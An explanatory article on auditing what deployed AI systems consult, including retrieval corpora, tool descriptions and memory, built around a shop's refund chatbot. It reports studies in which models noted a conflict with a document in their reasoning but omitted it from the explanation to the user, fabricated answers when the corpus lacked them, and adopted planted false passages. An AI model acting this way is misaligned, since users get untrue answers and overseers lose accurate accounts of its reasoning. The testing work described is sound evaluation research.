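# Auditing the sources an AI system consults instead of the model itself

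## What a deployed model consults and what an audit can examine

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a large body of text during training. Companies that deploy such a model seldom rely on that training alone. They connect it to their own documents, web search, other software and notes saved from earlier conversations, and the model also uses text from these sources to produce its answers. Two shops that license the same model can give the same customer opposite answers because their help pages differ.

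Researchers and companies have mainly evaluated AI systems by giving the model standard questions or tasks, scoring the results and publishing the scores. But in daily use, the model's answers may depend on text that someone else supplies. Auditors could inspect that text instead, checking whether it is true and current, who wrote it and who can change it. Whether this would be a better use of their time depends on what goes wrong in practice and which kind of audit would catch it. To judge that, they need to know how the text reaches the model.

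### A refund question, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a widely used design for supplying documents to a model. A search step fetches passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name.

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot of this kind. The shop takes back most goods within 30 days, but opened electronics only within 14. A customer who bought and opened a pair of headphones three weeks ago asks whether she can still return them, and the correct answer is no.

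Long before she asks, the shop's software cuts each document in the corpus into chunks. The corpus, also called the knowledge base, is the collection of documents that the system searches, and chunks are short passages that it will later find or miss as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Smaller systems can divide documents more carefully. RTR's *RAG Chatbot*, the technical documentation of a chatbot that the Austrian telecoms regulator runs to answer questions about the EU's AI Act, recommends chunks of 500 to 1,000 characters that each hold one coherent train of thought. Cutting at a fixed length is simpler, but it can separate a rule from its heading. For example, "within 14 days of delivery" may end up in one chunk and its heading, "Opened electronics", at the bottom of the previous one.

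An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places the text in a space where passages of similar meaning lie close together. RTR's vectors have 1,024 numbers each. When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that picks the chunks closest to a query, compares it with the stored ones. RTR measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

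sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In a toy example with two-number vectors, RTR gets 0.97 for "cow" and "sheep", and still gets 0.63 for "cow" and "rose". Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the retriever returns the nearest chunks however poor the match. The score also doesn't reflect whether a chunk is true or how old it is, so an outdated refund page can score as high for the headphone question as the current one.

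Next the software assembles the enlarged prompt. In RTR's chatbot, this contains a role for the model, a task, a set of rules (answer only from the provided sources, cite them), the retrieved passages and the user's question. The passages can take up at most 22,000 tokens (word pieces), or about 88,000 characters. The model never receives the passages that ranked too low to fit, which the interface lists in gray. The search can therefore find a document in the corpus that is not used in the answer.

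Finally, the model generates its reply from the passages in the prompt and from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any source. On one standard set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. But Germany's data protection authorities, writing as the Datenschutzkonferenz in the *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), warned that a model may reproduce what it learned in training and discard the supplied documents, particularly where the two conflict. For example, a model trained on the websites of thousands of shops may well have learned that 30 days is a normal return period.

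The search step has become less rigid since 2020. In many newer systems an AI agent, which is a model that calls tools in a loop, decides what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results are sufficient, as Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Grep All You Need?*. Some agents don't use vectors. Those in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) search the raw files with ordinary command-line tools, and they beat strong conventional retrievers on several benchmarks. Agents complicate an auditor's work because the passages the model receives depend partly on the search terms it chose, whereas in the shop's pipeline the retriever selects them. When an agent misses a document, the cause may be the model's search terms.

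### What else enters the context

A context source is anything outside the model whose content the system gives the model at the time of use. Documents from a corpus are one of several kinds.

Operator instructions are the most constant of the sources a deployed model consults. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the agent software puts a fixed block of instructions, the system prompt, at the start of every call to the model. It also sends a description of each available tool, with the tool's name, parameters and behavior. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and includes the result in the next input. The model therefore reads both a tool's description and its results, and either can be wrong. Many tools come from programs called MCP servers, which use a common connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, and can also supply data and ready-made prompts.

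Coding agents typically load further instruction files on every turn and also draw on agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with code. According to the programming tutorial site Real Python, the agent always has each skill's description in its context but loads the full text only when it picks the skill for a task. An auditor who inspects one recorded context will therefore miss most of the skill text the agent could have loaded.

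Stored memory differs from the other sources because the model can write it. The memory tools tested in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose context keeps growing, let a model create, update and delete files that persist across conversations, so text the model wrote in one conversation can affect its answers in later ones. Web search, by contrast, returns text written by strangers. The Datenschutzkonferenz requires operators who connect external sources to check that the data are lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and notes that web search regularly fails these requirements.

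The refund answer could depend on several of these at once. The chatbot needs a tool to look up the delivery date, and the outcome would change if a saved note showed that a colleague had promised this customer an extension.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes the engineering judgment that the quality of every response depends primarily on what the model is allowed to see in its context. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, tried to measure this effect by holding the model fixed in each setting and varying only the context. The study ran over 300 simulated conversations in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. With vague instructions, weak tool descriptions and little reference material, the agents' mean score was 3.15. With clear instructions, well-described tools and a proper corpus, it was 5.49, and critical failures fell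 from 4.11 to 1.33 per conversation. A third version with extra safety rules scored slightly lower, at 5.16.

The results call for some caution because Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the evaluation software, AI models did the scoring, and the poor context was deliberately made poor. The experiment also changed instructions, tools and documents together, so the effect of the documents alone is unknown. It does show that an agent's behavior can change a great deal while the model stays the same.

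### Consulted text and training text

Work on auditing "data" mostly concerns the training corpus, the text from which a model learned. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an influential blueprint for such audits, discusses data in this sense. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) likewise lists training data, alongside model weights and architecture, as a component that auditors sometimes examine. The corpus of a RAG system is separate from the training corpus. The Datenschutzkonferenz stresses that the system builds the enlarged prompt anew for each question without changing the model.

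Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index a system consults can change its answers without any retraining. They asked the same system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, once with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and once with one from 2018. When the index matched the year in question, 70% of the answers were right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index, only 12% of answers named the 2016 office holders, and with the 2016 index, only 4% named those of 2018.

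Auditors can open the shop's refund page, see that it is wrong and have someone correct it the same afternoon. They have no comparable way to find the sentence about 30 days in a model's parameters. An operator can also restrict a document to certain users, whereas the Datenschutzkonferenz notes that nobody can control which users get access to which information inside the model. But a corpus can change the day after the audit, so findings about a busy company's documents may be out of date within a week, while findings about a fixed version of a model last until the provider replaces it.

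Connecting a model to clean documents does not fix flaws in the model itself. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's view of the law, a model that its developer trained unlawfully remains unlawfully trained after an operator connects it to a corpus.

### Three kinds of audit

*Auditing large language models* defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results to those concerned. What the auditor chooses as the entity makes a large difference here, and an equation from Lewis and colleagues helps to mark the boundaries. Write *x* for the question, *z* for a retrieved passage and *y* for the answer. One version of their system then computes

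p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the few highest-ranked passages. The factor p(*z* | *x*) is the retriever's probability for a passage given the question, and p(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the model's probability for an answer given both. The shop's chatbot puts all its passages into one prompt instead of weighting them separately, but it has the same parts.

- A **source audit** is a systematic examination of context sources: their content, origin, access rights and changes. In the equation it concerns the stock of passages from which *z* comes. At the shop, the auditor compares the refund pages with the actual terms of sale and finds out who can edit them.
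- A **model audit** examines the model's own capabilities and behavior, apart from any one deployment's sources. It concerns p(*y* | *x*, *z*) for questions and passages of the auditor's choosing, or for questions with no passage at all. An auditor might give the model invented refund policies and count how often it follows them.
- A **system audit** examines model, retriever, sources and tools working together, and so concerns p(*y* | *x*) as a whole for one deployment. The auditor sends the headphone question to the live chatbot and records both the retrieved chunks and the answer.

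Other papers classify audits differently. *Auditing large language models* separates governance audits of the developer, model audits before deployment, and application audits of finished products. The application audit comes closest to a system audit, though it also covers legal compliance and long-term impact. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses "system-level audit" differently, for an audit of the controls around a powerful model, such as the security of its weights and the monitoring of its users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) places data pipelines and logging under "operational audits" because failures can come from parts other than the model.

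Existing measures focus more on the model than on its output or inputs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% target the model, 42.6% its output, and 16.2% data or other input (one measure can count more than once). Citing this work, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) put the share for the full system at 3% in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The searches behind these counts covered papers up to 2023, before RAG was widespread in products, so the counts are better evidence of a habit in the field than of current practice with corpora. Davis and colleagues also reviewed 58 documents on audits that extend beyond the model and found that many present model metrics as system performance. One supposed audit of systems that classify melanoma measured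 only model-level quantities such as sensitivity.

That substitution can mislead badly. Sen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two harnesses (the software that builds the prompt and runs the tools), using the same stored conversations and the same kind of keyword search. The model answered 93.1% of 116 questions correctly in one harness and 76.7% in the other. The better harness supplied some search results before the model began and adapted its instructions to the type of question. Neither a source audit nor a model audit would have revealed the gap.

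### Three ways to get the headphones wrong

Suppose the chatbot tells the customer that she may return the headphones. The same wrong sentence can have quite different histories.

A chatbot's wrong answer about a shop's return policy may come from an old page. The shop once accepted all returns within 30 days, and nobody removed the page that promised this. The retriever finds the page and the model repeats it. A model audit would not flag this, since the operator wants the model to follow the supplied text. A source audit would catch the page before any customer asked. A system audit would catch the error only if the auditor took the correct terms from outside the corpus. One measure that the software company Red Hat recommends in its e-book *Engineering RAG for the Enterprise* (2026) is "answer faithfulness", the degree to which the retrieved passages support the answer. The chatbot's wrong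 answer would get full marks on this measure because the old page supports it.

In another possible case, the prompt includes the current page, which states the 14-day rule plainly, but the model answers with the 30 days it learned in training. A source audit would find nothing wrong. A model audit can detect this tendency by giving the model passages that contradict common knowledge, and the result is useful to every company that deploys the same model. A system audit would show this particular error, and a log of the prompt would prove that it contained the right passage.

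A current page can also be in the corpus but never reach the model, because chunking split the rule from its heading or because other passages filled the available space. The page is accurate and up to date, and the model might have followed it, so an audit of only the documents and an audit of only the model would both pass. An auditor who reads the chunks instead of the original documents might notice the missing heading. But ranking depends on the question, so reading the documents alone can't show which of them a given question will retrieve. The Datenschutzkonferenz notes a related weakness in which conditions spread over a long text may belong together logically without being close in meaning, and the search then retrieves only some of them.

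A model can also answer correctly when retrieval has failed. If the customer had asked about an unopened kettle, a model without the refund page might still have correctly said 30 days. It therefore matters that RTR tests retrieval and answers separately. Using a prepared pool of questions, it compares the sources its chatbot retrieves with the expected sources, and the chatbot's answers with the expected answers. It also withheld half of the questions from the developer that built the system.

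## Which errors come from the sources and which from the model

An operator who learns that a chatbot gets a quarter of its answers wrong still doesn't know what to fix. The search may have missed passages the model needed, or the model may have misused the passages it had. An auditor who records both the retrieved passages and the answers, as RTR does, can work out how many errors came from the search and how many from the model.

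### Splitting accuracy in two

Let *r* be the share of questions for which the system supplies the needed passage, *a*₁ the accuracy on those questions, and *a*₀ the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy *A* is then

*A* = *r* · *a*₁ + (1 − *r*) · *a*₀

Suppose the shop's chatbot gets the right passage for 80% of questions and answers 90% of those correctly. It also answers 20% of the other questions correctly, from what the model learned in training or by luck. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, so it gets 24 out of 100 questions wrong. In 16 of these the passage was missing, and in 8 the model had it.

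If the shop halves its retrieval failures, *r* rises to 0.9 and accuracy to 83%. If it switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes when given the right passage, *a*₁ rises to 0.95 and accuracy only to 80%. Retrieval is the better target in this example because it causes more of the errors. A shop with *r* = 0.95 and *a*₁ = 0.8 would gain more from the better model. In either shop, the choice also depends on what each repair costs.

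Each added percentage point of *r* raises accuracy by *a*₁ − *a*₀ points, which is 0.7 here. Better retrieval therefore improves accuracy only a little when the model can't use the passages or already knows the answers.

### Measuring the three numbers

Test sets usually label one or a few documents as the correct source for each question, so an auditor might count retrieval as failed whenever none of them is retrieved. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this shortcut with four retrievers. Of the results with no labeled document, between 28% and 72% still contained the answer, with higher shares for stronger retrievers. The shortcut therefore makes *r* look too low. It also makes *a*₀ look too high, because the model uses the retrieved text to correctly answer many of the questions counted as retrieval failures.

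The relevant *a*₀ is the accuracy of the running system when its search has failed. Testing the model with retrieval switched off may give a different figure, because having the wrong passages can affect a model differently from having none. In *MuninAI* (2026), a study of a research assistant, Qwen models that received abstracts without the requested value tended to treat it as unavailable and decline to answer. Without any abstracts, they tried to answer from memory and were sometimes right.

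Improving *r* also changes *a*₁. The simplest way to find more of the needed passages is to retrieve more chunks, but most of the extra ones will be useless. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B the correct document along with others that the retriever had ranked highly but that didn't help with the question. Accuracy fell from 56.4% with the correct document alone to 42.8% with one such distractor and 37.8% with eighteen. Llama 2 is an old and small model, so the drop may differ in size for newer ones.

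*r* can be low because the document is absent from the corpus, because software garbled it when converting a scanned page to text, or because the retriever ranked it too low. *Retrieval or Representation?* held the search method fixed while varying how documents were transcribed and prepared, and concluded that this preparation explains most of the gains that newer retrievers show on multilingual and visually complex documents. A source audit can find absent and garbled documents, but not badly ranked ones.

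The three numbers don't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know", so two systems with equal accuracy can still serve their users very differently. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the formula further by whether the model answers or declines. In one set of questions, each required combining facts from two Wikipedia passages, and one search method found both passages only 15% of the time. Given the same search results, Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B both answered 26% of these questions correctly. But when passages were missing, Apertus declined 4% of the time and Qwen3.5 declined 57% of the time. Overall, Apertus gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions and Qwen3.5 to about 25%.

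### Changing the retrieval and keeping the model

*Retriever or reasoner?* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Spain's central bank, applied this kind of separation to real supervisory work. Bank supervisors read external auditors' reports and fill in a standard template of 30 questions. The study tested whether a RAG system could fill it in first, using 20 bank audit reports. An AI judge scored the system's answers against the supervisors', and experts checked them further.

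The study tested each of five models with four kinds of retrieval: lexical (matching words), semantic (matching meaning), a hybrid of the two, and an "oracle", an idealized search that supplies the right passage. With a perfect oracle, *r* equals 1, so the measured accuracy is *a*₁. Three of the models, Llama 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 70B, can run on the bank's own computers, which matters for confidential reports. The other two, Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in the cloud. Because every combination was tested on the same questions about the same reports, the researchers could attribute a difference to the retriever or to the model.

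Alonso-Robisco and colleagues report that semantic retrieval raised accuracy by about 6.2 to 6.3 percentage points for Kimi and Llama 70B. With equally strong retrieval, Llama 70B was statistically indistinguishable from the best cloud model. The two smaller models fell behind, especially on the more complex questions of judgment. Finding the right page of an audit report helps less when the question is how a supervisor should interpret it, and questions of judgment remained the main limit for the systems as a whole.

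Changing how a system retrieves records can greatly change its accuracy. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) uses synthetic company accounts to test whether a system can work out why a payment doesn't match the books, choosing among 15 causes and "no failure". With the same model and prompt, a search by similarity of meaning recovered under 1% of the needed records, and the model named the right cause in 2% of cases. A search that followed recorded links between invoices, payments and ledger entries recovered 78% of the records, and accuracy rose to 72%. Of the remaining errors, 95 came from missing records and 15 from faulty reasoning over sufficient records.

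The two results differ so much largely because of where retrieval started. An invoice and the payment that settles it may share almost no wording, so searching by meaning was close to useless in Ghawate's accounts, but it works well on the prose of audit reports. Ghawate also counted 254 correct diagnoses that the model reached without all the required records. These belong to *a*₀ in the formula, and an auditor who saw only the final answers would wrongly conclude that the system had found the records it needed.

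### Passages that are present but false

In all of these experiments, every supplied passage was good. The formula's most serious gap is that it assumes the same. The shop's outdated refund page is on the right subject and the retriever finds it, so a careless auditor would count it toward *r*.

A third term repairs this. Let *r* now cover only true passages, let *f* be the share of questions for which the system supplies a false one, and let *a*ᶠ be the accuracy on those questions:

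*A* = *r* · *a*₁ + *f* · *a*ᶠ + (1 − *r* − *f*) · *a*₀

Suppose the supplied passage states an old rule for 10 of every 100 questions, so that *r* is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Suppose also that the model follows false passages as often as true ones, 90% of the time, and answers correctly whenever it doesn't follow a false one. Accuracy is then 0.63 + 0.01 + 0.04, or 68%. A test whose expected answers came from the same corpus would still give a score of 76%.

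The third term also shows a tension in what operators want from a model. They want it to follow the documents, which raises *a*₁, and to resist them when they are wrong, which raises *a*ᶠ. How well models do both is an empirical question.

### When a passage contradicts the model

ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, had already shown that false passages can override answers a model would otherwise get right. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) repeated the test with later models and 3,629 questions about news events. They first asked each model every question without a passage, to see what it knew. Then they supplied a passage that supported the right answer, one that supported a planted wrong answer, or one that lacked the answer.

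They also varied the instructions. A plain prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if the two disagreed. A checking prompt told it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its answer mainly on the passage. The table gives the results in percent for events from before the models' training data ended.

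| Model | Adopts planted answer, plain prompt | Adopts planted answer, checking prompt | Correct with true passage, plain prompt | Correct with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

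The models' lack of knowledge explains only part of these errors. On questions it had answered correctly without a passage, GPT-5.1 still adopted the planted answer 33% of the time under the plain prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini did so 74% of the time. The checking prompt made both kinds of error more common.

Models rarely seem to override a true passage with a wrong answer from memory. Under the plain prompt, 8% to 23% of answers were wrong or missing despite a true passage. This is an upper limit on how often models overrode the passage, because it includes refusals and other mistakes. Under the checking prompt, nearly all the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost on true passages became refusals.

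When Lai and Huang reworded the prompt to warn the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and tell them to trust their own knowledge first, GPT-5.1's adoption of planted answers on questions it knew fell from 33% to 13%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model tested. A system audit that includes both true and false passages could therefore lead to an easy fix.

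The repair works much less well for facts a model never learned. On events from after the training data ended, the six models tested adopted between 72% and 94% of the planted answers under the plain prompt. Even with the warning, o4-mini adopted 75% on the more recent of these questions. A shop's return policy and most of what companies put in a private corpus are facts of this kind. If the page is wrong, the model has no knowledge to compare it with, so someone has to check the page.

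The experiment has limits. An AI model wrote the passages and judged the answers. Each prompt contained only one passage, whereas a real search might return a second one that contradicts the first. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model reliably answered correctly, and had an AI write credible documents arguing for a wrong answer. When given these documents and asked the questions as multiple choice, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude relied on their own knowledge more often than the others. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict between the document and what the model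 knew. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation given to the user.

Luo and colleagues also had the models use the false documents in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An operator who relies on the model to report bad documents will mostly hear about the absurd ones, which a human reader would probably notice anyway. The model may not flag a refund page that was correct two years ago, because the page is still plausible.

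### When the passage doesn't hold the answer

If neither the passages nor the model's memory contains the answer, the model should decline. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) recounts earlier work on "sufficient context", which established that models often answer anyway. Lai and Huang found that GPT-5.1 could answer only 5% of the questions about later events from memory, yet it declined just 60% of the time when the passage lacked the answer.

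*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) studies the problem using Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding features. Its corpus contains the game's wiki as of March 31, 2025, and 300 of its questions are about things added later. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the corpus lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up an answer of 8. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could tell a customer that a discount launched last week doesn't exist.

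Across 27 models, a single search made correct refusals more common than no search in 38 of 40 configurations. But when the model could judge the results and request up to two more searches, correct refusals were less common than with a single search in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at declining. An operator can't assume that upgrading the model or making the search more elaborate will make the system decline when it should.

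Telling a model to abstain helps when evidence is missing but much less when evidence is false. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports this pattern from earlier work and a similar one in its own tests. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created the false-evidence condition by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing that passage with four others that held no answer. A model can notice that an answer is missing by comparing the question with the passage, but a passage with a false answer looks complete.

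The missing Minecraft pages and the missing discount are gaps in the corpus, which auditors can look for by checking the sources. The model and its instructions determine whether an answer acknowledges such a gap or fills it with made-up information, and only tests that include unanswerable questions can measure this.

### A deleted document and a remembered fact

Operators usually want the model to answer correctly even without the passage. But it should not be able to do so when the system must no longer disclose a fact, perhaps because a person has exercised a legal right to have personal information erased or a court has sealed a record. When the operator deletes the document, *r* falls to zero for that question, and *a*₀ should be zero as well.

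*Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026), a perspective paper at the search conference SIGIR, argues that deleting records can't guarantee that an AI system will stop revealing a fact. Operators delete records, such as pages and files, but their duty is usually to withhold a particular fact. One record may hold both a colleague's job title, which anyone may know, and her medical condition, which the system must not reveal. Even after the record is deleted, the system may still state the fact from what the model learned in training or piece it together from the remaining documents.

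They propose asking the same questions before and after the deletion. Some target the revoked facts, and others are lawful questions the system should still answer. The auditor records whether revoked documents appear in the search results or citations, and separately whether the answers disclose the revoked facts. A third run leaves the documents in the index but filters them out of the search results, as many operators do.

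Tavakoli and Sanderson demonstrated the method with claims about Wikipedia pages, a keyword search and the small model Llama 3 8B. Before deletion, the system disclosed the fact in 17% of 1,000 probes. Deletion reduced this to 0.5%, and filtering to 1.0%. Refusals to the probes rose from 12% to about 27%. Deletion did not harm the search on lawful questions, but filtering did, because weaker documents moved up to fill the empty places.

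Deletion removed most of the leakage in this test, but the small remainder may still matter. A rate of 0.5% means one disclosure in every 200 such questions, and an auditor who sent only 100 probes to a system with that rate would see no leak about 60% of the time. The rate could also be quite different in other systems, since Tavakoli and Sanderson present their figures as an illustration from one simple system. Models can remember a great deal of public information. In Lai and Huang's test, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions about older news events without being given a passage.

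Even a careful source audit can't detect the remaining leaks. The auditor would confirm that the document is gone from the corpus and the index, and could search the other documents for copies of the fact. All of these checks can pass while the fact survives in the model's parameters, which the audit doesn't examine. Search logs would show no problem either. Citations help little because the share of answers with any citation fell from 64% to 8% after the deletion, and tracing an uncited answer to its origin takes other methods.

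The danger depends on where the fact has appeared. If it appeared only in a company's internal files and the company uses a standard model, the model was probably never trained on it. In that case, Tavakoli and Sanderson see the main risk as access controls failing to keep restricted documents out of the search results, which an audit of sources and search logs can check. If the fact was once on the public web, or if the company trained the model further on its own files, the model may be able to reproduce it. The auditor then has to ask the running system for the fact in many wordings and read the answers.

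## Checking a corpus for false, outdated, contradictory and missing content

Auditors can find false pages and gaps in a corpus before any customer asks a question. In the accuracy formula, correcting a false page lowers *f* and adding a missing page raises *r*. The table lists the steps of a corpus audit, with invented findings from the online shop.

| Step | What the auditor measures | What a finding looks like |
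|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owners | Share of documents with a current owner | Forty help pages belong to someone who has left |
| Provenance and versions | Share of documents with a known origin, date and version | Nobody knows who uploaded the warranty terms, or when |
| Duplicates and superseded documents | Copies and old versions that the search can still find | The old 30-day refund page is still in the index |
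| Contradictions | Share of facts that conflict with another passage | One page promises delivery in two days, another in four |
| Coverage | Share of real questions that some document answers | No page explains how to return a gift |
| Access rights | Documents that the wrong users can retrieve | The customer chatbot can find supplier prices |
| Parsing and chunking | Differences between the original and the stored text | The 14-day rule has lost its heading |

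The order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, an auditor who finds two pages with different delivery times needs to know which page is newer and whom to ask.

### Owners, origins and versions

An inventory lists every document the system can search and names someone responsible for each. A page without an owner may be correct today, but nobody will update it when the policy changes. Microsoft offers a tool that flags inactive and ownerless sites so that administrators can archive them or prompt an owner to act before Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, uses the content.

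Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who changed it and when. In *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, Shin (2026) describes a way to keep part of this record with little effort. When a document enters the corpus, the software computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the document does. A list of file names, hashes and upload times then shows which documents the corpus held on a given day. A single hash of the whole list shows whether anything has changed since.

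Shin reviewed seven evaluation tools in early 2026. They could record the versions of prompts, models and test questions, but Shin found none that could show which documents were in the corpus when a test ran. Shin calls this the corpus-provenance gap. If someone deleted thirty help pages and a chatbot's score dropped five points that month, with no change to the model or the prompt, the tool's records wouldn't show the deletion.

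Hashes can't identify near-duplicates, because even an extra space at the end of a page changes its hash. A document's hash also stays the same when the operator cuts it into smaller chunks, although the new cuts may separate a rule from its exception. Shin therefore recommends recording the chunking settings as well.

### Pages that used to be true

Identical hashes reveal exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, an auditor can compare the documents' vectors and read the closest pairs. Some pairs will be an old and a new version of the same text. The retriever can't distinguish the two because they are almost equally similar to the question, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

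Other replacements are worded very differently from the documents they replace. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The report that disclosed the flaw matches her question well. The release note announcing the fix uses different words and ranks 420th among 2,300 documents, so the system answers that the flaw is still open. An auditor comparing vectors would miss this pair too. Someone who knows the subject has to record that one document overrides the other.

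*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how much harm outdated documents do. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They counted how often the old guidance made a model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any document. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened for 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates were 66% and 75%. Many RAG prompts, including the one in RTR's chatbot, contain such an instruction. Stronger models are also affected. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had right.

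Dating each page helps less than stating when its content stops applying. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the stated date of the question, and the models' answers changed little. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A page's owner can therefore help a large model by writing "valid until March 31, replaced by the new refund terms" on the page, provided that the sentence ends up in the same chunk as the rule.

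The simplest remedy is to remove old versions from the index, but some users need them. For example, a developer running version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform, may ask about that version. *VersionRAG* (2025) uses this example and proposes a retriever that keeps track of versions. It answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

### Searching for contradictions

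To find out whether a page is false, an auditor normally has to compare it with something outside the corpus, such as a shop's terms of sale, which is slow for thousands of pages. Contradictions are easier to look for because the auditor can compare passages within the corpus. If two passages truly conflict, at least one is wrong. This method can't detect an error that every page repeats.

One approach is to build an index of facts. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, had a language model extract claims from each document as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "opened electronics, return period, 14 days". The software groups claims about the same entity and attribute and flags any group in which two documents give different values. The consistency score is

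1 − (number of conflicting groups) / (number of all groups)

The researchers tested this on five clean articles and five copies with altered facts. The index had 882 groups, of which 58 were in conflict, for a score of 0.93. Each flag lists the documents responsible for a reviewer to check. But the model had extracted only 34 of the 40 facts the researchers checked, and the software can't compare facts that are missing from the index. It would also fail to match "Spain" with "Kingdom of Spain".

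González and Díaz found several correct answers that were based on contradictory passages. When asked when Louis XVI was executed, the system gave the right date, January 21, 1793, although it had also retrieved a passage that said January 28. A reviewer who read only the answer would have approved it, and a user who asked a slightly different question might get the wrong date. The test corpora were small and artificial, so error rates could differ in a real company.

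*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, an AI agent that searches for contradictions instead of indexing every fact. CLAIRE starts from one short factual statement, retrieves passages that may be relevant, reasons over them and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two people with similar names differ, or request an explanation of a technical term. Finally, it gives the statement an inconsistency score between 0 and 1 and shows its evidence to a human reviewer.

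One Wikipedia article said that the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. His own article gives his date of birth as February 27, 1902, which would make him 34. No passage states that he wasn't 29, so finding the error requires searching for his biography and calculating his age.

Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE and human annotators to build WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts of which 34.7% contradict something else in the encyclopedia. On the test half, CLAIRE classified 69.3% correctly. Calling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%, and a simpler system with one search and one model call scored 69.0%. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact at random, CLAIRE ranks the inconsistent one higher 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The set is harder than ordinary text because the researchers filtered out obviously consistent facts, but these results are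 still too weak for a tool that corrects pages without human review.

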